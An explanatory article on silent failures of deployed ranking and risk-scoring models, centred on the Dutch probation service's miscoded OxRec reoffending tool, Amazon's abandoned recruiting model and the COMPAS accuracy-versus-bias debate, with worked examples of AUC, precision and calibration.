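# Silent Failures of Deployed Ranking Models

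## What is a ranking model, and when does one fail silently?

A ranking model scores each item or person in a set, and software or staff use the scores to put them in order or sort them into priority or risk groups. Ranking models determine which posts come first in a social media feed, which products appear first in a shop's search results, which job applicants a recruiter reads about and which offenders count as high risk. Most learn how to score from past records, such as which posts people clicked or which offenders reoffended.

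Sorting works on any set of numbers, so a ranking model with a wrong formula or data months out of date still returns a complete list. People can keep acting on its rankings because the model may run without the crash or error message that often reveals a fault in an ordinary program.

### From features to action

The simplest ranking models involve no learning. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (2017) describes a college admissions officer who puts school grades and test scores on a common scale, gives each a weight of one half, adds them, sorts the applicants by the total and takes the top 500. More elaborate models follow the same steps. A function turns features, which are properties of the item or person that bear on the prediction, into a score. The scores determine the order, a cut-off separates the top from the rest, and somebody acts on the result. That person need not follow the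 order strictly. In the admissions example of *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, the officer treats the order as advice on whom to consider closely, interview and admit.

A learned model gets its weights from data. Engineers train it on past cases, each with its features and a label, which is the recorded outcome they train the model to predict and later check it against. The label may be a click for a feed, or a new offence for a probation service. Labels seldom record the outcome people ultimately care about. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, advises teams to start with behaviour they can observe directly, such as whether a user clicked or downloaded a ranked item, rather than try to predict whether the user is happy. The click is then a proxy label, a measurable outcome used in place of the one that matters.

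The social network X has published large parts of its ranking code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through it. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and drops those that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. It attaches features to the rest, including whether the author has X's paid blue checkmark. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post, such as the probability that the user will like, reply to or repost it, and the weighted sum of these is the post's base score. Multipliers adjust that score. With the default values in the code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56 percent of its base score (0.75 × 0.75). The software then applies more filters and mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. The published code sets all 30 ranking weights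 to zero, because the real values are in a configuration outside it. An outsider with access to some 615,000 lines of code therefore cannot tell which kinds of engagement the ranking rewards, let alone whether it ranks well.

### Why risk scores belong to the same family

A feed and a form that grades offenders by risk seem to have little in common, but the arithmetic is the same. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, write the usefulness of a ranking as a sum over its positions:

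usefulness = w₁ × rel₁ + w₂ × rel₂ + … + wₘ × relₘ

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the item at position i, and wᵢ is a weight that never increases down the list. In a feed, the weights shrink because people give less attention to lower positions. For safety inspections of m sites, relevance is the probability that a site has a fault, and the weight −(i − 1)/m reflects the wait before an inspector arrives. In both cases, the best list orders items from highest to lowest true relevance. Singh and colleagues find score-based ranking in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, at Airbnb, in the allocation of housing services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in US kidney exchange.

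Triage uses a ranking to allocate scarce resources. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who allocates a limited stock of housing vouchers or health screenings by a ranking of predicted failure rates. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that risk scores in medicine and criminal justice predict how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes, and that people often read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. They object that such a score leaves out what the intervention would achieve, so the person at greatest risk may not be the one who would gain most from help. Their objection is to what the score predicts, so it holds however accurate the score is.

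A feed shows the top of the list, whatever the scores are. But a service that sorts people into fixed bands, with everyone above a certain score in the high-risk group, depends on the scores themselves as well as their order.

### Ten applicants, three of them suitable

Suppose ten people apply for a job, three of them are suitable, and the employer will interview three. A good model puts the three suitable people in the first three places. A random ordering puts an average of 0.9 of them there (3 × 3/10). It puts none of them there 29 percent of the time, since 35 of the 120 possible trios contain no suitable person, and all three there less than 1 percent of the time.

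Two measures distinguish such orderings. Precision in the top three is the share of the first three places held by suitable applicants. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists the general measure as precision at k. AUC, which covers the whole list, is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable applicant scores above a randomly chosen unsuitable one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It can be computed from all pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable applicant. As *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) sets out, a correctly ordered pair counts as one, a tie counts as a half, and the total is divided by the number of pairs. Three suitable and seven unsuitable applicants make 21 pairs.

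| Ordering | Places of the suitable applicants | Precision in the top three | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | 1.00 |
| Near miss | 1, 4, 5 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 7 + 5 + 5 = 17 | 0.81 |
| Poor | 2, 6, 9 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 0.48 |

The near miss and the poor ordering send the same number of suitable people to interview, and only the AUC shows that one of the two models has learned something. A single list is weak evidence of a model's quality. Chance alone puts exactly one suitable person in the top three 53 percent of the time, more often than any other number, and a decent model will sometimes do the same. The employer also never learns that the people in sixth and ninth place were suitable, because nobody interviewed them.

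Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the applicants who get a score of 0.7, for example, about 70 percent should turn out suitable. Suppose the good model scores the three suitable applicants at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the other seven between 0.06 and 0.15, with those seven scores adding up to 0.75. All ten scores then add up to 3.0, which matches the number of suitable applicants. Halving every score leaves the order, the precision and the AUC unchanged, but the scores then add up to 1.5, half the true number. An employer who interviews the top three will notice no difference, but one who interviews everyone above 0.5 will go from three interviews to none, because the best applicant now has a score of 0.40.

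Conversely, a model that gives all ten applicants a score of 0.30 matches the overall frequency exactly but does not rank them. Every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

The halving does not change AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUC for this in medical use, where decisions often depend on the probability itself. Some designs separate ranking from estimation. In the patient-ranking method of *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026), the first score only sets the order and has no clinical meaning as a number. A second step converts that score into an estimate of benefit, which the method can compare with a minimum threshold. This step cannot reverse the order of any two patients.

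In a feed like X's, though, bad calibration can also put posts in the wrong order, because the score is a weighted sum of several predictions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 5. Post A has predicted probabilities of 0.10 for a like and 0.01 for a reply, and post B has 0.04 and 0.02. Post A ranks first, with a score of 0.15 to post B's 0.14. If the model mistakenly doubles all its reply predictions, post B ranks first, with 0.24 to post A's 0.20, even though the reply predictions alone still rank the two posts correctly.

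### Why nobody notices the poor list

The good list and the poor one both have ten names in order, and a reader who does not already know who is suitable has little to go on except the order. People trust that order a good deal. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, report a study in which volunteers searched with Google while the experimenters swapped the top two results for some of them. When the swap put the better result second, the volunteers still clicked the worse one above it more often, 12 times out of 36 compared with 9. The counts are small, and quality also affected clicks. When the upper of two swapped results was the better one, the lower drew only 2 clicks in 28.

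Radlinski and Joachims found that users of their search engine for academic papers clicked the fifth result for about 5 percent of queries. Users clicked the result ranked fiftieth more often than that when it was shown in first or second place. If clicks are used as the label, the model looks better than it is, because people click what it has put on top.

People can notice some bad rankings. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) warns that customers may see that an entirely random list makes no sense and stop trusting it, so its experiment swapped only neighbouring results. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found diapers and oven cleaner among the US retailer Target's recommendations for a six-pack of flavoured beer. But manual review cannot cover a large shop's output, and most errors are less obvious. When two expert reviewers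 at Target independently judged 498 recommendations as acceptable or poor, they agreed on 85 percent of them, compared with the 71 percent expected by chance.

### Silent failure and its three histories

A silent failure raises no error and changes no metric that anyone is watching. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of the software that serves language models, contrasts silent failures with loud ones such as crashes, server errors and timeouts, which alert staff immediately. In a silent failure, the software returns a success code and passes every standard health check, but the content is wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes the same pattern in machine learning generally, where a system stays available and gives technically valid answers while their quality falls.

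Whether a failure is silent depends on the organisation as much as on the model. A fall in purchases of recommended products is a silent failure at a company that doesn't track those purchases daily, but not at one that does.

Accounts of silent failure often conflate three kinds, and Zinkevich gives an example of each from Google. In the first, the model is wrong from the start. Engineers at Google Plus, a former social network, had a data pipeline that dropped older posts because their product ranked fresh ones. They copied it for another product in which older posts still mattered, and the copy kept dropping them. In the second, the model breaks on a particular day, as when a feature that was present in 90 percent of cases is suddenly present in 60 percent. In the third, the model gets worse gradually. A table used by the Google Play app store went without updates for six months, and refreshing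 it raised the app install rate by 2 percent. The fault began the day the updates stopped, but the damage built up too slowly to be assigned a date.

Which check can detect a failure depends on whether the model broke suddenly, decayed slowly, or was wrong from the start. Comparing this week with last week will catch a sudden break but can easily miss slow decay. It cannot catch a model that was wrong from the start, because the model was just as wrong last week. Wrong scores can stay in use for a long time, as they did for years in the Dutch probation service's risk tool.

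### Failing at the task, or at the choice of task

In a capability failure, the system does a poor job of the task its makers specified. For example, a hospital asks for a ranking of patients by their risk of falling, but a programmer mixes up two columns of data, and the patients at the top of the list fall no more often than those at the bottom.

In a value failure, the system does its specified task well, but the task or its trade-offs are not what they should be. For example, a library asks for a ranking of books by their chance of being borrowed, gets an accurate one, and ends up showing its readers only bestsellers.

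Either kind of failure can be silent. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that user trust and retention gradually declined with a ranking system meant to surface relevant and useful content but tuned for clicks and quick interactions. It also describes a system that lost key inputs when it had to respond quickly. Its output became vaguer and sometimes wrong, while response times and error rates stayed within bounds.

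A salient flaw is the one defect of a system that draws press, legal or internal attention. For models that rank people it is usually bias, and checking for bias does not test whether the model can pick suitable people. Suppose the ten applicants are five women and five men. A random ordering gives each of them the same chance of an interview, so over many lists it selects women and men at equal rates. An auditor who compares only those rates will approve a model that finds 0.9 suitable people on average where a good one finds three. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool became famous for its bias against women, and far fewer people asked whether it could pick good engineers. When any ranking model has one notorious defect, people may examine that defect without checking that the model can do its basic job.

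## How did the Dutch probation service use wrong risk scores for years?

In 2018, the software for a risk tool at the Dutch probation service began applying the wrong formulas to many people. Dutch lawyers and politicians argued in the summer of 2020 about whether the tool led to ethnic profiling, but none of them raised this fault. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found it in 2025 and described it in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026.

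### What the tool predicts

Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands. One of their main jobs is to advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, which includes estimating how likely a person is to reoffend. From 2018 they used OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), a ranking model from the University of Oxford, and staff had to fill it in for every person they advised on.

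The Dutch version has thirteen inputs: sex, age, length of detention, whether the offence was violent, earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems. The software uses these to calculate the probability of any new offence (general reoffending) and of a violent one, within one year and within two. It also assigns a risk category. For general reoffending, a risk below 30 percent is low and one above 50 percent is high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10 and 30 percent.

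Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software copied the percentages and categories into their reports, through which they reached the courts. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and in every case the estimate was for general reoffending.

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. As Appendix C of *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* explains, each answer adds a fixed number to a person's score or subtracts one. In the version for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The software then puts the sum into a formula. The formulas for the Netherlands come from Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, who tested the model on Dutch data. For general reoffending within two years, the formula is:

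risk = 1 − S^exp(c × (sum − 0.0392))

S is a baseline probability of staying free of new offences for two years. It is 0.4450 for people released from prison and 0.5612 for people who were not in prison, so the same sum normally gives former prisoners a higher risk. The value of c is 0.8604 for former prisoners and 0.7741 for the others. The constant 0.0392 stands in for migration background, which the Dutch version has no question about.

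### Three faults in the installed code

The Inspectorate examined the program code, its design document and its version history, and found three implementation faults that had been there since the launch:

- The software used the formula for non-detained people on detained people, and the other way round.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-detained.
- For general reoffending it added 0.512 for a drug problem, where the published parameter is 0.571.

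Consider a person with a drug problem whose answers add up to exactly zero with the right parameter. With the wrong one they add up to −0.059. The published formulas then give these two-year risks of general reoffending:

| Version of the software | Detained six months or more | Not detained |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 54.3% (high) | 42.9% (medium) |
| Wrong drug parameter only | 52.5% (high) | 41.5% (medium) |
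| Swapped formulas only | 42.9% (medium) | 54.3% (high) |
| Both faults, as installed | 41.5% (medium) | 52.5% (high) |

The drug parameter lowers this person's risk by less than 2 percentage points and does not change their risk category. Under the formulas, it cannot lower anyone's risk by more than about 1.9 points. The swap changes the same person's risk by more than 11 points, up or down depending on whether they were in prison.

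For people with short sentences, the misclassification cancelled out the swap. The software classed someone who had been in prison for four months as non-detained, but the swap made it apply the formula for detained people, which was correct. This group was large. In the data that Fazel and colleagues used, 76 percent of released prisoners had served less than six months. A spot check with a typical short sentence would have shown the software using the correct formula. Fixing only the swap would have made the software start using the wrong formula for all these people.

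### A Swedish model for Dutch offenders

The model would have had problems even if the code had been correct. The Oxford researchers fitted it to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service used it on prisoners, but also on offenders who had never been detained and suspects who had not yet been convicted.

When Fazel and colleagues tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people assessed in 2011 and 2012, it predicted far more reoffending than occurred. Within two years, 44 percent of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the Swedish ones. The researchers lowered the baseline risk and multiplied the whole sum by a single number. Their plan also allowed them to re-estimate every parameter, but they judged this unnecessary because the predictions now matched the observed totals. The Inspectorate disagrees and thinks the service should have had the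 model retrained, either on the validation data or on the records it had collected since 2018.

Eleven of the thirteen inputs also had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. A parameter fitted to one definition may not suit the other. Fazel and colleagues thought these differences might partly explain why the model did worse on Dutch data.

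One of the original model's two further inputs was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data had no record of it, so the researchers calculated as if nobody had it. This does little harm when testing the model on a whole population, because adjusting the baseline corrects for any constant that applies to everyone. But staff had no field for entering psychosis, so individuals who had it got scores that were too low.

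The other was migration background, which the service left out to avoid discriminating directly. Instead, the formula applied 30.75 percent of that parameter to everyone, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. The parameter is negative, so the Swedish model gave people with a migration background a slightly lower risk, and leaving the question out raised their scores. For a detained person like the one in the table, the published formula gives a result about 2.7 points higher than it would with the full parameter.

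Fazel and colleagues report that OxRec had an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, for violent reoffending among released Dutch prisoners. For Sweden, the Inspectorate gives 0.75 and Fazel and colleagues give 0.76. On the Inspectorate's scale, performance falls from "reasonable" in Sweden to "limited" in the Netherlands. The Dutch result is still respectable for the field. Fazel and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which the HCR-20, a widely used and much slower assessment of violence risk, reached 0.60. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) report 0.71 for OxRec.

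So a correct installation would have given the service a modest ranking model at best. Of the released prisoners whom the recalibrated version rated high risk, 60 percent reoffended, compared with 44 percent of all released prisoners. Half of those who reoffended had not been rated high risk.

### How many people got the wrong category?

The Inspectorate estimated the combined effect of the faults by simulation. For general reoffending, the installed version gave the wrong category in 21 percent of cases, too low in 14.4 percent and too high in 6.7 percent. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, about 6 percent of categories were wrong. Underestimates of the probability of general reoffending were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimates by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

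The "cases" in these figures are combinations of inputs, not people. Appendix B of *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes how the Inspectorate generated every possible combination, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the score for each one twice, once correctly and once as the service's software did. Rare combinations count as much as common ones. The 21 percent figure covers the combined effect of the coding faults and the two omitted inputs, but not any harm from the old data and the changed definitions.

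The press release and news coverage left out these qualifications. In its press release, published in English as *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectorate wrote that the risk had been wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. The Dutch text, as reprinted by Security Management, makes the same claim ("circa een kwart van de adviezen"). Both versions round 21 percent up to a quarter and treat combinations of inputs as actual recommendations. DutchNews.nl reported in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time.

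Even the direction of the errors could be different in real cases. In the simulation, 75 percent of the errors for general reoffending were underestimates, and DutchNews.nl reported that the tool had put the risk too low in most cases. But the swap lowers scores only for people who spent six months or more in detention, and they made up 1,962 of the 15,401 people in the Dutch validation data. It raises scores for people who were not detained, and there were 6,329 of them. If the caseload since 2018 has had a similar mix, the swap overstated the risk of about three times as many people as it understated. The drug parameter and the missing psychosis field lower scores, but mostly by smaller amounts. This is only a rough indication, because the mix may have changed since 2012 and the Inspectorate did not count real cases, but it is enough to doubt that actual offenders' scores were mostly too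 low.

### What the 2020 dispute was about

The dispute began when Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, published a critical article on OxRec. He argued that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. A newspaper reported the story, and the MP Michiel van Nispen put questions to Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection. *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020) records their exchange.

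Dekker replied that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status and not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin. The Inspectorate later pointed out that neither he nor the probation service had explained why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity.

Two of Van Nispen's other questions came close to the real fault. He asked how much insight the service had into the source code. Dekker answered that it had insight into the algorithm and its development, because the developers had worked openly and published their articles for anyone to read. Van Nispen also asked whether the margins of error were large. Dekker cited the validation study by Fazel and colleagues, which he said showed accuracy within the range expected of such tools.

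That study supports his claim about the model, but not any claim about the program that probation staff were using. It was a validation study, which tests whether a model's predictions match what happens to people. Checking that the installed code calculates the model correctly is a separate step called verification. Fazel and colleagues ran their analysis in their own statistical software on research data, so their AUC applies only to the formulas in their article. The service ran separate code in its case management system, and the Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors in that code. A minister who had asked for evidence of verification in 2020 would probably have found very little.

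The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed a person's probability by only 0 to 2 percent on average. If that is right, it affected risk scores far less than the swap did. But an input can discriminate even if its effect is small, and it is harder to justify if it adds little accuracy. Old concerns about discriminatory variables were among the Inspectorate's reasons for investigating the service, and that investigation led someone to read the code.

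### Tests that would have exposed the swap

A tester could have found the swap in an afternoon before launch, using one invented offender. The tester would have entered the same thirteen answers twice, changing only the detention, and compared the results with a hand calculation from the published formulas. For two people like those in the table, the correct results are 54.3 percent after a year in prison and 42.9 percent without detention. The installed software would have returned 41.5 and 52.5 percent. The test needs a prison sentence of at least six months, because the misclassification of shorter sentences would mask the swap. The error in the drug parameter would have been harder to find, because a tester who accepted differences of 2 points would have missed it.

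The service could also have noticed something wrong without recalculating any scores. Fazel and colleagues found that very few non-detained people had a predicted risk of general reoffending above 50 percent. The swapped formula puts more of them above that level, so a regular count of high-risk ratings in each group might have looked odd to someone who knew the study.

From 2020 onwards, the first people scored had completed two years, so comparing predicted with actual reoffending, separately for detained and non-detained people, could also have tested the calibration of the installed version. AUC would have been much less useful. The swap changed neither the order of the non-detained people nor their AUC, because they all got the same wrong formula and a higher sum still meant a higher risk.

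The service made no such comparison. Fazel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a prospective validation was under way in the Netherlands, but the Inspectorate found that the service did not revalidate the tool periodically after launch. Knowledge about algorithms was spread across the three organisations, and no person or body was responsible for maintaining them. Staff were poorly placed to notice problems themselves because they often never hear whether someone has reoffended, and the software did not show them how much each answer contributed to the score.

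### Did the scores change anyone's sentence?

The service's main defence is that OxRec never decided anything. The service describes the score as a mirror for professional judgement, and staff could depart from the score if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgement matched the OxRec category in 78 percent of cases. The Inspectorate could not determine how often staff would have reached the same judgement without OxRec.

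The score appears to have influenced staff's judgements. The software displayed it immediately before asking for the final judgement. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that if the tool indicated a low risk and they thought the risk was medium, they could check whether the percentage was a point or two from the boundary and adjust their judgement. The installed software was not precise enough for that advice. Some of the five staff members the Inspectorate interviewed gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, and it could decide the matter when they were in doubt. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, although the researchers did not consider the score decisive.

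The effects of the wrong scores are unknown. The Inspectorate did not study how the scores affected advice or how courts used that advice. The state secretary argued in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that nobody can establish this afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement. Jessica Westerik, director of the probation organisation Reclassering Nederland, told Dutch television that she could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reported. An MP asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment, and the answer was no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*).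 The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that there were none if nobody can reconstruct the advice.

The Inspectorate said the service could have retrained the model on the records it had gathered since 2018. If those records include the thirteen inputs, the service could use them to recalculate old scores and count how many people it had put in too high a risk category and how many in too low a category.

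The Inspectorate warned the service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. State Secretary Van Bruggen later defended the delay in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), saying that a pause affected the daily work of many staff and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. During the pause, staff assess the risk of reoffending without the tool, and a colleague may check the result. In its letter, the ministry promises to fully verify the code before OxRec returns. It reports that the swap was repaired and mentions a few other changes without listing them, so it is unclear from the letter whether people with short sentences now get the right formula.

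The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, according to *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. In it, the ministry also anticipated political attention to the neighbourhood and income inputs. The Inspectorate had concluded that using these inputs was unlawful as things stood, because the service had not met the strict conditions that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights sets for likely proxies for race or nationality. The service had taken no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination since Van Dijck's article. In March 2026, Van Bruggen told parliament that the question was still under study, that the service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions, and that a progress report should follow in the autumn.

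## When people look for bias, do they check whether the ranking works?

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to pick out the best job applicants from their CVs. Like OxRec, the software had a more basic problem than the one people argued about. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relies on five anonymous people familiar with the work.

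The team, about a dozen people in Edinburgh, wanted software that would rate candidates from one to five stars. One of Dastin's sources said the ideal was an engine that would take 100 CVs and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Amazon had collected those CVs over ten years, and most came from men.

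By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but that did not rule out other forms of discrimination.

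Later in the article, one paragraph describes a different failure. Because of problems with the data, the models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs. Dastin's sources said Amazon shut the project down while the technology was "returning results almost at random". If ten of the 100 CVs came from suitable people, a random top five would include none of them 58 percent of the time.

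A ranking can be heavily biased and also close to random at identifying good candidates. Suppose male and female applicants are equally qualified, and a model ranks all the men above all the women but orders each sex at random. It will find good engineers no more often than random selection would. Dastin describes models that showed signs of both problems. They learned to give little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' CVs. Such a preference disadvantages women and also seems a poor way to find engineers of either sex.

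The evidence for the near-random results is thin. Dastin gives no measure of accuracy, so "almost at random" is an impression from people who worked on or near the project. The tool was experimental, and Amazon said it "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

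If the sources are right, the people involved at Amazon knew about the failure and the company ended the project, so it was not a silent failure internally. But the capability failure got less attention when the story was retold. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) summarised the Reuters story for Fortune on the same day. Its full headline gives discrimination against women as the reason for the closure, and the article mentions the random recommendations in one sentence near the end.

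### The functionality assumption

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers who worry about an AI system usually take for granted that it works, which the paper calls the functionality assumption. They then debate whether the system is fair, explainable or open to misuse before anyone has shown that it does its job.

They want the first question to be whether a product works. If it does, people have to weigh its benefits against its harms, and they may reasonably disagree. If it doesn't, there is little to weigh, and the case for taking it off the market is much simpler. Claims about performance are also often easier to test than claims about ethics.

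Raji and colleagues find the same assumption in fairness research. Researchers often look for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which presumes that a model is accurate, or at least useful, before anyone adds a fairness constraint. They cite an early method by Feldman and colleagues that removes differences in outcome between groups while preserving rank, which makes sense only if the original ranking was right. If applied to models like Amazon's, the method could have evened out the results for women and men while keeping an almost random order.

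To show that systems often fail, Raji and colleagues started with a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They kept the 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was supposedly AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the tags into four families of failure.

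| Family | Kinds of failure | Example from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Software that infers criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, built after two-thirds of the records had to be thrown out |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of their face searches |
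| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |

OxRec's swapped formulas would count as an implementation failure, and so, probably, would the data problems at Amazon.

Not every case is a capability failure. In 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure because the system put so much emphasis on catching cheats and so little on protecting innocent people, which makes it a value failure. It is hard to say how far it was also a capability failure, since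 the experts' estimates of the error rate ran from 1 to 30 percent.

The 283 cases support the claim that many deployed systems have failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often systems fail, because the repository collects reports of problems and the researchers kept only the failures. The cases also fit poorly with the claim that the press pays too little attention to malfunctions, since someone had to notice each one before it could enter the repository. Raji and colleagues give better evidence of neglect from policy documents. They cite a review by Jobin and colleagues, which found that few AI ethics guidelines acknowledge that AI might not work as advertised.

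### COMPAS and the bias dispute

The most famous dispute about bias in a ranking model concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores US defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the scores on a 137-item questionnaire and keeps the calculation secret. In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been charged with new crimes within two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that the software was biased against black people.

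The charge was that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. Northpointe and several academics replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups. Of those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white ones reoffended. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both its error rates and the meaning of its scores, and much of the argument was about which of these counts as fairness.

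Neither measure tests whether the model is good. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants, of whom COMPAS flagged 46 percent as medium or high risk. Those counts make it possible to work out what would have happened if a lottery had flagged 46 percent of each group instead:

| | COMPAS, black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants | Lottery, black defendants | Lottery, white defendants |
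|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% | 46% | 46% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% | 54% | 54% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% | 51% | 39% |

The lottery treats the two groups identically on the first two rows, the measures that made COMPAS notorious. It fails Northpointe's measure, in the third row, only because the groups reoffended at different rates.

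ProPublica said it set out to test both the accuracy of the COMPAS scores and their bias, and *Machine Bias* called the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". The methodology reports a concordance of 63.6 percent for the three risk categories and 66.4 percent for the ten scores. Concordance is a measure similar to AUC that accounts for when people reoffend. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 percent and cited 70 percent as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. A reader in 2016 could have concluded from these figures that COMPAS ranked people only moderately well, but most of the argument that followed was about race.

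Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, noticed an "underlying assumption in the conversation" that the algorithm predicted better than people do, as she recalls in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). She could find no research that proved it, so she and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested it on ProPublica's data.

Researchers recruited 400 volunteers online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, including their age, sex and criminal history. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and were right 63 percent of the time on average. When the researchers pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent. COMPAS scored 65.2 percent on the same 1,000 defendants, which Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate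 than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes as statistically the same.

Dressel and Farid also trained simple models. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that one with seven features reached 66.6 percent accuracy. Another used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 items. More complicated models did no better. Farid attributed this to a lack of further signal in the data, so the limit on accuracy may come from the task rather than from COMPAS.

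Equivant replied that the study confirmed that COMPAS met the accepted AUC standard of 0.70. Equivant's position is compatible with the study's. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) also reports an AUC of 0.70 for COMPAS, and an accuracy of 66 percent. That paper had already examined whether COMPAS predicts better than a count of prior offences, so some fairness researchers were checking whether COMPAS worked before Dressel and Farid published.

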